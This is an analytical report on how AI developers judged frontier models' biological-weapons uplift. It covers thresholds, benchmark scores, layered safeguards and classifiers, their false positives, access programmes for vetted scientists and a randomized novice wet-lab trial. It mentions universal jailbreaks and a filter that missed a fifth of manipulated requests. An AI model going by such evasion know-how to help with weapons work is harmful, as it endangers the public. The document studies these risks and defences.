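Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) assesses the model against a "critical capability level", the company's term for an ability that may pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so substantially increase the actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

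Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level. The company tests its models only at intervals, so a model could reach a critical level between two assessments, and the alert threshold is meant to give warning before that happens. When a model reaches the threshold, the company studies it more closely and draws up a plan, though the model may still be below the critical level.

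Deep Think reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold, and the company concluded that it needed more evaluation to determine whether the model had also reached the critical level. Because it could not rule this out, it launched Deep Think with safeguards before it knew whether its policy required them. These were measures to block dangerous answers, limits on use, monitoring of conversations and penalties for abusive accounts. An internal council reviewed the case for the safeguards before the launch.

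Google DeepMind's main evidence came from 15 experts, eight internal and seven external, who worked through attack scenarios with the model. The company then asked them how much the model would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without AI, but estimated that the model would help substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process. The company did not publish the size of their estimates.

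Troubleshooting scores mattered less in these developers' decisions. Google DeepMind used an early, single-answer version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and the ProtocolQA questions. It reported the results only in a chart of Gemini models, where Deep Think outscored its predecessors on every test. The company treated the knowledge these questions test as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm.

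The model's longer answers had also become more detailed and sometimes more accurate, but they did not consistently get a user through every bottleneck step. Outside testers found occasional errors that only an expert would notice.

### How the threshold changed by November

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) states that further analysis confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level. The company did not publish that analysis. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has since concluded that the model that prompted its own precaution was below its threshold.

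Google DeepMind also placed the newer Gemini 3 Pro below the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached, but the company had rewritten that threshold in September. Gemini 3 Pro was not a weaker model, since its VCT score showed no statistically significant change and it did better than earlier models on LAB-Bench, especially on questions about cloning.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) now places a model at the critical level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The old wording mentioned only low-resourced actors. The new threshold is based on the harm the company expects rather than a person's ability to cause harm, and it no longer mentions protocols.

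In the earlier ten-step procedure with one manual bottleneck, advice raised a beginner's chance of success from 0.7 to 1.9 per cent. That is almost a threefold increase, which might well count as a substantial change in ability. It amounts to 1.2 extra successes per hundred attempts, so if each success killed 10,000 people, the advice would add 120 expected deaths per attempt. Whether that is harm "at severe scale" depends on how many people try and what level of harm the company counts as severe, and the threshold contains no figure for either.

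Google DeepMind had new evidence as well as new wording. Experts compared Gemini 3 Pro's answers with what a user could find on the internet alone and found minimal uplift, mostly saved time. An outside evaluator found that the model could save technically trained users time but gave less trained users little help and sometimes made things worse for them. The experts who tried ChatGPT agent had also seen more benefit for trained people. Google DeepMind also considered early results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices used several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had cited evidence of this kind for its decision that summer.

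In its evaluation, Google DeepMind marked answers down for offering little that was not already on the web. This criterion fits troubleshooting poorly, because an answer can contain nothing new and still solve someone's problem, as the colleague's remark about detergent did. The company also found that the answers lacked the detail a user would need, which is a stronger reason to think they would not help much.

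Google DeepMind kept its CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. In April 2026, version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* added a lower level for models that create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". In May, the model card *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026) confirmed that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had outscored every virologist on the VCT, had reached no critical level.

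### Grok 4 and the limit on answers

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests, as Fortune (2025) reported, although it had agreed at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities. The test results came out in August, in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025).

xAI removed the model's safeguards and gave it two troubleshooting tests. In BioLP-bench, a model has to find the one mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail, among other changes that do no harm. The version of Grok 4 for business customers scored 47 per cent and the consumer version 44 per cent, compared with 38.4 per cent for human experts. On the VCT's text-only questions, the two versions scored 60 and 71 per cent. xAI set these results beside the virologists' average of 22.1 per cent and called Grok 4's performance "superhuman".

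Grok 4's 71 per cent is not directly comparable with the virologists' average, which includes questions with images, about two thirds of the test. xAI also did not specify whether the model had to pick one answer or select every true statement. Even GPT-6 Astra scored lower on the full select-all test more than a year later, so easier questions or an easier format probably contributed to Grok 4's score.

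xAI gave Grok 4's "strong dual-use biological capabilities" as its reason for adding filters on a narrow set of biological topics to all its products. It had not measured whether the model helped novices, and it cautioned that a high score did not necessarily mean increased risk. It therefore applied the filters without a finding of uplift, and judged the overall risk of misuse low with its safeguards in place.

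xAI (2025) had no need of such a finding under its Risk Management Framework. Its condition for release is that a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from an internal set that it developed with SecureBio. The condition applies to the product with its safeguards on, whereas the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind thresholds concern what a model could do without them. xAI focuses on events that would cause more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage, which is a lower bar than OpenAI's thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

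In February, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) had listed 15 per cent on the VCT as an example of a possible threshold, and gave the best model's score at the time as 35.4 per cent. If xAI meant the threshold to apply to models without safeguards, leading models had already exceeded it. The August framework sets no VCT threshold and does not explain the omission.

xAI published more tests with Grok 4.1 in November. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model scored 61 per cent on the text-only VCT and matched the human score of 79 per cent on multiple-choice ProtocolQA. Its BioLP-bench score had fallen to 37 per cent, just below the human baseline, and it scored 34 per cent on interpreting figures, compared with 77 per cent for people. xAI acknowledged that the human baselines probably underrate specialists working in their own area, and wrote that it had added filters "in response to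 these results".

xAI also published a test of the new filter, which missed 3 per cent of restricted biology requests. That is within the 1-in-20 limit. When the requests included an attempt to manipulate the filter, it missed 20 per cent. xAI did not specify whether the limit covers such attempts, and the answer would decide whether the filter was good enough.

### What eight companies had published by June 2025

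Before these decisions, Ho and Berg had compared what eight companies published about biological testing. They counted ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's tests of Llama 4 were even less comprehensive. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not said publicly whether they tested for biological risks. These companies may have run tests privately, but Ho and Berg counted even a line or two on methods and results as publication.

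Automatically marked questions made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. In a July 2025 table, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, listed a controlled trial with human participants for Anthropic but none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

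The comparison soon went out of date for xAI, which published biological results within ten weeks, and for Google DeepMind, which gave far more detail about Deep Think than it had about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta has since published its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which defines thresholds by the catastrophic outcomes a model might contribute to, including chemical and biological ones. Less had changed at other developers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with a published safety policy as of December 2025, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral are not among them.

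This gap matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral have all released such models. Because a developer cannot filter, monitor or cut off a downloaded copy, it has to decide before release whether the biological risk is acceptable, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Without published scores, readers cannot tell how close the other downloadable models were to those that received safeguards. Outside testing provides only some of the missing information. Ho and Berg noted that the research organisation RAND had tested more than 30 models, but that outside evaluators tested less often than companies, might not get access before release, and sometimes withheld the models' names.

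### The decisions side by side

| Developer | Model and date | Troubleshooting evidence cited | Stated conclusion | Safeguards applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | VCT and LAB-Bench, with little influence on the decision | Could not rule out the threshold | ASL-3 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Virology questions, written ProtocolQA, Gryphon set | Treated as High without definitive evidence | Those required for High |
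| xAI | Grok 4, July 2025 (card in August) | Text-only VCT, 60 and 71%; BioLP-bench, 47 and 44% | Strong biological capabilities, low risk with safeguards | Refusals and topic filters |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Single-answer VCT and ProtocolQA, in a chart | Alert threshold reached, critical level undecided | Blocking, monitoring, account penalties |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | VCT, no significant change | Below the alert threshold | CBRN safeguards kept |
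| Meta | Llama 4, April 2025 | Few published biological tests | No comparable decision announced | No company filters on downloaded copies |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral | Models up to June 2025 | None known to Ho and Berg | No comparable decision announced | No company filters on downloaded copies |

### Why similar scores led to different decisions

The first four models in the table all did well on virology troubleshooting questions, although their developers used different versions of the test. None of the companies had a rule that tied a decision to such a score. Each used its results according to what it was trying to establish.

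Anthropic had to show that its model was far enough below the threshold, so a worrying result that it could not explain away was enough to trigger ASL-3. Google DeepMind took much the same approach to Deep Think. By November it was including a safety margin in its assessments and had a formal designation, "cannot rule out", for models that might have reached a critical level. OpenAI relied on its advisory group's judgement.

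xAI had to show only that its product rarely answered restricted questions. This avoids the hardest problem, because nobody has to estimate what a novice could achieve in a laboratory. It also makes the result depend heavily on which questions are in xAI's internal set, which outsiders cannot inspect. And since the same 1-in-20 limit applies to every model, a far more capable successor to Grok 4 would need no better a filter, even though each answer that got through could do more harm.

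The companies also differed over how much practical difficulties protect the public. In August, Google DeepMind acknowledged that making such weapons is prone to failure and requires specialised skills and restricted materials, but it did not rely on this to clear Deep Think. These obstacles count for more under its November threshold, because anything that makes an attack likely to fail reduces the expected harm. Anthropic had been too unsure about hands-on skill to treat it as decisive for Opus 4.

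xAI wrote in August that leading models "significantly lower the barrier to entry" for biological weapons, citing a 2025 paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey. In November it cited the same paper for the weaker claim that they "may" do so, without explaining the change. Neither card discusses whether a lack of manual skill would stop a novice.

Troubleshooting tests also leave out the difficulty of getting equipment. Ho and Berg quoted virologists who point out that suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, but they also included the counterargument that many people already have access to one. Advice could matter more for those people, since they already have the laboratory that a chatbot cannot provide.

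Google DeepMind's framework, like Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, takes account of other developers. The company can conclude that its own release adds little risk if an equally capable model is already available with few safeguards. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least protected model lowers the standard for all the others. Google DeepMind recognised part of this problem in the same document, writing that its safeguards would effectively reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

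## How the need for repeated help shaped the safeguards

The tests behind the 2025 decisions lasted a few days at most, and many consisted of separate written questions. Anthropic and OpenAI designed their safeguards around an attacker who keeps returning to a model for weeks or months, which those tests had not measured. This assumption had little influence on how close each company judged its model to be to a threshold, but much more on what the companies blocked and whom they exempted.

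### An attacker who needs help for weeks

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a non-expert would need "substantial and persistent guidance", meaning dozens of queries over weeks if not months. Anthropic developed this threat model with Deloitte, SecureBio and a Frontier Model Forum workshop. It fits the kind of work the experts had described, which is slow and often goes wrong in ways that people cannot ask about in advance.

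OpenAI reached nearly the same view. It worked with outside experts to map the stages of a biological attack and look for steps that an attacker cannot skip and where AI could help a lot. It concluded that an attacker would have to "persistently probe the model" over weeks or months.

A filter is more likely to catch an attacker who needs repeated help. Suppose it misses one dangerous request in six, and each request has the same independent chance of getting through. An attacker who needs five answers would get all five on the first try only about once in 7,800 times (6⁵ = 7,776). With dozens of requests, the filter is almost certain to catch at least one.

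But a safeguard's misses may not be independent of one another. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, its term for prompting strategies that reliably defeat a model's protections across a whole subject. Someone who has one can get the thirtieth answer about as easily as the first. Anthropic therefore concentrated on making such strategies hard to find and on noticing them quickly. In its May 2025 announcement, Anthropic said the measures targeted "extended, end-to-end" work on weapons and did not aim to stop people extracting single pieces of commonly available information.

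Anthropic's policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The company took this to mean significant obstacles on the most likely routes to harm, and rejected a stricter reading that would require it to block every route or stop every attempt. This standard is workable, but it makes the protection depend on the threat model. If Anthropic has misjudged which routes are likely, the safeguards could meet the standard and still leave the most likely routes poorly protected.

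### Live filters and later review

Both companies added several layers of protection. The table compares what Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4 with what OpenAI described for ChatGPT agent.

| Layer | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Refuses dangerous weapons-related requests | Refuses help with weapons and gives only general answers on riskier biology |
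| Checks during the conversation | Classifiers read both sides and block dangerous content | A fast filter picks out biology, then a reasoning model checks the content |
| Review afterwards | Stronger classifiers look for what the live ones missed | Automated systems and human experts look for users to ban |
| Search for weaknesses | Rewards for outside researchers, monitoring of forums and black markets | Rewards for selected researchers, monitoring of social media |
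| Exemptions | Vetted organisations | A trusted access programme, still in preparation |

Anthropic's classifiers are separate AI models that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds. To train them, Anthropic described prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and uses that could be acceptable but were relevant to the threat, then generated artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

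A live classifier has to be quick and use little computing power because it runs while the user waits. A later review can use more computing power and so perform better, but it comes too late to stop someone who needs only one answer. If someone needs help for two months, a review that identifies the account in the first week still cuts off most of the help. OpenAI relied on misuse taking time when it said its enforcement would catch any misuse that got past the filters before it led to severe harm.

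OpenAI and Anthropic can act against accounts as well as individual messages. OpenAI bans users who try to create a biological threat, tries to stop them returning under other accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn, limit or cut off a user it suspects of a violation. Under the policy, a block by a live filter is not in itself a violation, so a student can set off the filter with an innocent question without breaking the rules.

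Later review also requires someone to keep the conversations, which conflicts with the privacy terms of some business customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) proposes storing the data in cloud systems the customer controls. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from the autumn. In the meantime, eligible customers could use its Fable 5 and 5.1 models with no data retained, which presumably leaves little to review later.

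These layers don't help where a company has switched them off. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Contractors are probably easier to identify than members of the public, but 11 months is longer than the weeks or months that Anthropic thought an attacker would need.

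### Where OpenAI draws the line on troubleshooting

OpenAI sorts biological content into three main categories. Weaponisation covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, and the model refuses to give it. High-risk dual-use biology covers any help that meaningfully enables someone to design, modify, grow, stabilise or deploy a self-replicating biological agent, even if the goal is a vaccine. Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations that would not directly enable someone to do an experiment. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics.

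The student measuring protein in milk should still get a full answer, because milk contains no self-replicating agent of the kind OpenAI has in mind. A student whose virus culture keeps failing may get only a general explanation, even if the virus is harmless and the mistake is just as ordinary. That student wants to fix the culture, so an answer too general to act on does not solve the problem.

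OpenAI reported that, on difficult prompts from testers with relevant doctorates, training alone led the agent to respond safely 88 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for o4-mini. The live monitors are meant to catch the remaining unsafe responses.

| Monitor | Share of target content it caught | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter, looking for any biology | 96% | 74% |
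| Reasoning model, looking for high-risk content | 84% | 65% |

A mistaken flag from the fast filter wastes little more than computing time, because the reasoning model then checks the content. If the reasoning model also flags it by mistake, the user loses an answer. In testing, about 35 per cent of the reasoning model's flags were wrong, and it missed 16 per cent of the content it was meant to catch. OpenAI had deliberately chosen hard examples, including borderline cases and attacks that had beaten an earlier version, so neither figure is a rate for everyday use. The company said it put catching dangerous content ahead of avoiding mistaken flags.

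These figures also leave out much of the burden on scientists. OpenAI's experts labelled each example by its content, so the monitor's blocking a detailed answer for a vaccine researcher counts as a correct decision. The 35 per cent includes only content that OpenAI would have been willing to show anyone.

### If a short session is enough

Anthropic conceded that a novice might get a very useful plan from the model in a short time and carry it out without using the model again. It was not confident about how likely this was. It thought someone with weeks or months to spend would be far more likely to benefit from continuing advice, and it provisionally left short interactions out of its main analysis.

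In Anthropic's planning trial, Opus 4 greatly improved participants' plans within two days, which gives some reason to take the possibility seriously. But the plans still contained critical errors, and a novice working alone would discover them in the lab with nobody to ask.

The value of a short session depends on how many problems people can foresee. In the earlier ten-step procedure, advice at every step raised the beginner's chance of success from 11 to 35 per cent. If a planning session gave the same help with only five of the steps, the beginner would succeed about 19 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ × 0.8⁵), so the session would provide roughly a third of the gain from advice at every step. The share would be larger if a good plan could prevent most mistakes, and smaller if most mistakes were like the detergent problem, which nobody thought of until the readings disagreed.

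If a user can get enough help in one short session, the main remaining protections are the model's refusal training and the live classifiers, which apply from the first request. Anthropic said its classifiers aim to block every use of concern, including those that need only brief guidance, but that it was harder to be sure how much they reduced the risk when brief guidance was enough. Later review is much less useful in this situation because banning an account does not remove a plan the user has already saved, though review might still lead to a police warning while the laboratory work is going on.

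The assumption also fits novices better than trained scientists, who may need only one obscure answer and can handle most failures themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The case shows that account enforcement has to deal with professionally trained users, although Anthropic's statement does not establish that the scientists were making a weapon.

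### The cost to biologists

As Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* pointed out, a legitimate scientist and someone pursuing a weapon could ask many of the same questions. A classifier that reads only one question about a failed culture can't distinguish between them. To do so, a company can monitor what else the person has asked or vet the person by checking who they are.

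Even when a filter is accurate, most of the people it blocks will be innocent, because attackers are so rare. Suppose one in 10,000 biology conversations is dangerous, and a filter blocks all of these and one in 200 of the harmless ones. Out of a million conversations, it blocks 100 dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so 98 per cent of its blocks are mistakes.

In 2025 Anthropic tried to limit this burden by keeping its filters narrow. It said it had significantly reduced false positives before launching Opus 4 and expected the rest to affect only a narrow range of traffic. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters*, Anthropic's help page for developers, explains that the filters are not intended to block general scientific discussion or teaching. It also suggests having software send blocked requests to the less capable Sonnet 4. OpenAI withheld more from the general public,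 and acknowledged in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

Anthropic abandoned the narrow approach when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model launched "with almost all biology queries blocked". The system sent questions that triggered the classifier to a less capable Opus model. AI researchers objected soon after the launch, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. AIChief's *Claude Fable dodges the powerhouse of the cell* describes one apparent mistake, a refusal to discuss mitochondria, which are a standard topic in school biology.

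The risk from persistent novices does not explain such a broad block, for which Anthropic gave two other reasons: Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and the company worried about sophisticated actors, including state weapons programmes, who know how to disguise their intentions. It also said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Users in other fields got the model sooner, while biologists had to use a weaker one.

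In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in its tests. This is a large improvement for patients and students, but the false-positive rate cannot be worked out from it because Anthropic did not say how many of the questions were legitimate. Nor did it say how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses, only that it had checked that the classifier would "generally" still respond to harmful and dual-use research content.

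Professional biologists gained much less. Fable 5 still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic accepted that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presented results from the company's Mythos and Opus models and acknowledged that the company was blocking life science research tasks in its most capable model.

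### Access for approved scientists

Exemptions let a company keep strict filters for the public while still giving some laboratories the help those filters block. In May 2025 Anthropic offered them to organisations it already had a relationship with, after checking their legitimacy, basic security and record of following its rules. It continued to monitor exempted users and could switch the filters back on. OpenAI planned to give vetted customers detailed answers on dual-use topics while still blocking help with weapons.

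Access widened in 2026, mainly for institutions. In April OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, only for organisations that do legitimate research, work to improve human health, and have strong security and governance controls (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, 2026). In May it began sponsoring access for vetted developers working on pandemic preparedness (Buntz, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, 2026). In June it opened a preview of an updated version to eligible organisations worldwide (Tarre, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). The model left its preview stage in September (OpenAI, update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

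Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now gives approved professionals versions of its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biological safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company provides Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, and life scientists can apply through the programme for the model's advanced capabilities.

OpenAI has a separate programme for organisations that want to use its general models for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants about their internal controls, including whether a named person watches for insider threats and oversees access. Customers must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. A university or drug company can probably meet these conditions more easily than a small laboratory, and the programme is not open to people working alone. Its approved uses include supervised scientific education,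 so a student with a failing virus culture could get a detailed answer through a university that has joined.

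## Laboratory and computer trials with novices

The companies designed their safeguards around a novice who works in a laboratory for weeks and repeatedly asks a model for help. When Anthropic made its decision on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, hardly anyone had observed novices trying this, though Anthropic had run one small pilot. The first large trial began a month later, and its results came out in February 2026.

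### What a physical trial adds

People who grade a written plan can judge only what is on the page. In the milk example, a plan to rinse the glassware well and draw up the liquid slowly would get full marks. In a physical trial, the student has to produce two readings that agree, which means noticing that something has gone wrong, describing it to the model, deciding whether to believe the answer, and then following it despite having little practice with the equipment. A physical trial therefore tests manual skill and back-and-forth troubleshooting, which the written tests left out.

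Because the tasks have to be harmless, researchers choose stand-ins that need skills similar to those used in dangerous work. The results depend heavily on how hard these tasks are. If nine out of ten people succeed with the internet alone, even a perfect assistant can raise the success rate only from 90% to 100%. If one in fifteen succeeds, researchers need hundreds of participants to tell a real benefit from luck.

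A trial's results can also depend on who takes part and how long it runs. People with some laboratory experience may benefit more from a model than people with none. A short trial leaves less time to fail and try again, which is when troubleshooting help should be most useful. Researchers also have to keep the comparison group from using AI, including the AI answers that now appear at the top of ordinary search results.

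The models also go out of date while a trial runs. Luca Righetti, a researcher on the large trial, wrote for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out during it. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while the trial needed the full attention of four people for more than a year. Money was less of an obstacle, as the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with Righetti's figure of $2.9 million for the LAB-Bench question set.

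### Anthropic's pilot in 2024

In 2024 Anthropic asked eight people to carry out some basic laboratory protocols, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but all eight did surprisingly well on every task. The company did not treat this as strong evidence about uplift in either direction, but it did take the pilot as a sign that a lack of tacit knowledge might hold novices back less than many people had claimed.

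The reasoning is sound but limited. If laboratory work depended on know-how that nobody can learn from a screen, novices with only a screen should have failed, with or without Claude. The result was also unwelcome for Anthropic, which had written that it would worry less if novices always failed for lack of tacit knowledge. If some can succeed without it, more of the remaining difficulty lies in knowledge that a model can supply.

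But a person who can follow a simple protocol may still fail at a long and delicate one, and the pilot had only eight participants. Even a perfect result would not rule out a true success rate of 70 per cent, at which all eight would complete every task about 6 per cent of the time (0.7⁸). Anthropic acknowledged both limits and said the pilot showed the need for a larger study.

### The trial with 153 novices

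*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest and longest trial of this kind so far. Active Site, a nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025.

This is almost certainly the larger laboratory study that Anthropic said in September 2025 it was supporting through the Frontier Model Forum, together with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. Anthropic did not name the study and wrote about it as future work, although Active Site's laboratory sessions had ended two weeks earlier. But Hong and colleagues list the Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation as funders, and thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for help with designing and running the trial.

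AI companies helped pay for and shape a test of their own products. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design. The researchers registered their main outcome before the participants started work, and their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI.

Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with safety classifiers switched off. Before being assigned to a group, everyone had four hours of training in using such models.

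Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours. Nobody told them which protocol to follow, how the equipment worked or which materials they needed, and the stock list included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. The first task was a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together these three represent the central part of building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the fifth task, participants measured the amount of RNA, a type of genetic material, in a sample. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

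The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The table compares the results for each task in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* with the success rates the researchers had assumed from pilot simulations when they chose the trial's size.

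| Task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with models | Result, internet only | Result, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping cells alive | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Handling small volumes | No figure | No figure | 78% | 82% |
| Measuring RNA | No figure | No figure | 7% | 10% |

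The researchers had expected models to help most with assembling DNA, but this was the only task on which the group with models did worse, with two fewer people completing it. Novices in both groups found the second and third core tasks far harder than expected.

Personal ability seems to have mattered a lot. Participants had to succeed with the cells before they could try to produce the virus. If success at the virus task had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, only 2 or 3 per cent of people would have completed all three core tasks, but 5 to 7 per cent did, so the same few people tended to succeed at all three. One or two more of them in the group with models would have put that group ahead.

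### Signs of a modest benefit

Models helped most clearly with keeping cells alive. Of the people with models, 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 80 and 62.5 per cent, a difference that meets the standard (P = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable because the people who dropped out of one group may have differed from those who dropped out of the other. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

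The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts at every earlier one, so a small lead at the start can carry through the rest. Still, in a separate analysis of how far each person got, the estimated probability that models helped was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

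After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks in a single statistical model, which used more of the data than the main comparison but had not been planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

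### How much uplift the trial excludes

A trial can easily miss a real benefit when few people succeed. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17 per cent. A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubled success rate, by the method they had used to plan theirs.

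The trial excludes the very large effects that many specialists had expected. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the outcome before they could know it. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of participants would succeed with the internet alone and 27 per cent with models, a gain of 15 points.

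The 17 virologists in that survey were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 per cent. They thought the work would be much easier for novices than it was. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with medians of 8 and 16 per cent. The samples were small and the differences between the groups could be due to chance, but the results should still worry companies that ask specialists what a novice could do.

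The trial's short length also limits what its result shows about Anthropic's threshold, which allows up to a year. The 39 sessions add up to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, and the researchers barred participants from studying outside them. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. Participants had a working laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, the tasks did not add up to one continuous project, and the researchers had simplified the DNA task. These features affected both groups, so it is hard to say whether a more realistic trial would find more uplift or less. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

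### Wrong advice and useful videos

Participants with access to AI models sent them an average of 23 messages a day. Yet in surveys at the end of the trial, both groups named YouTube as helpful more often than any single model. This may be partly because those who found AI helpful divided their answers among several models. Videos can also show what healthy cells look like and how an experienced person moves, which text can only describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models helped them less, while those without them became more confident that models would have helped.

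Participants could get usable instructions from the models for keeping cells alive. For assembling DNA, however, Hong and colleagues report that the models frequently produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so a lack of manual skill does not explain the results of the DNA task. The group with models first requested materials sooner than the other group, but was no better at requesting the right ones.

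In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' conversations for SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They also found that the models had often given incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. In their comparison, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method, while a 2026 model gets both right.

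The 2025 result may become a poorer guide as models improve, because some novices failed by choosing the wrong pieces of DNA. Newer models are better able to prevent mistakes like this, which come from a lack of knowledge, but would make little difference to poor manual skill. Novices with a 2026 model might therefore get through more of the DNA task, though they could still fail at the practical work that follows. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected a success rate with models of only 7 per cent if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11 per cent in 2030.

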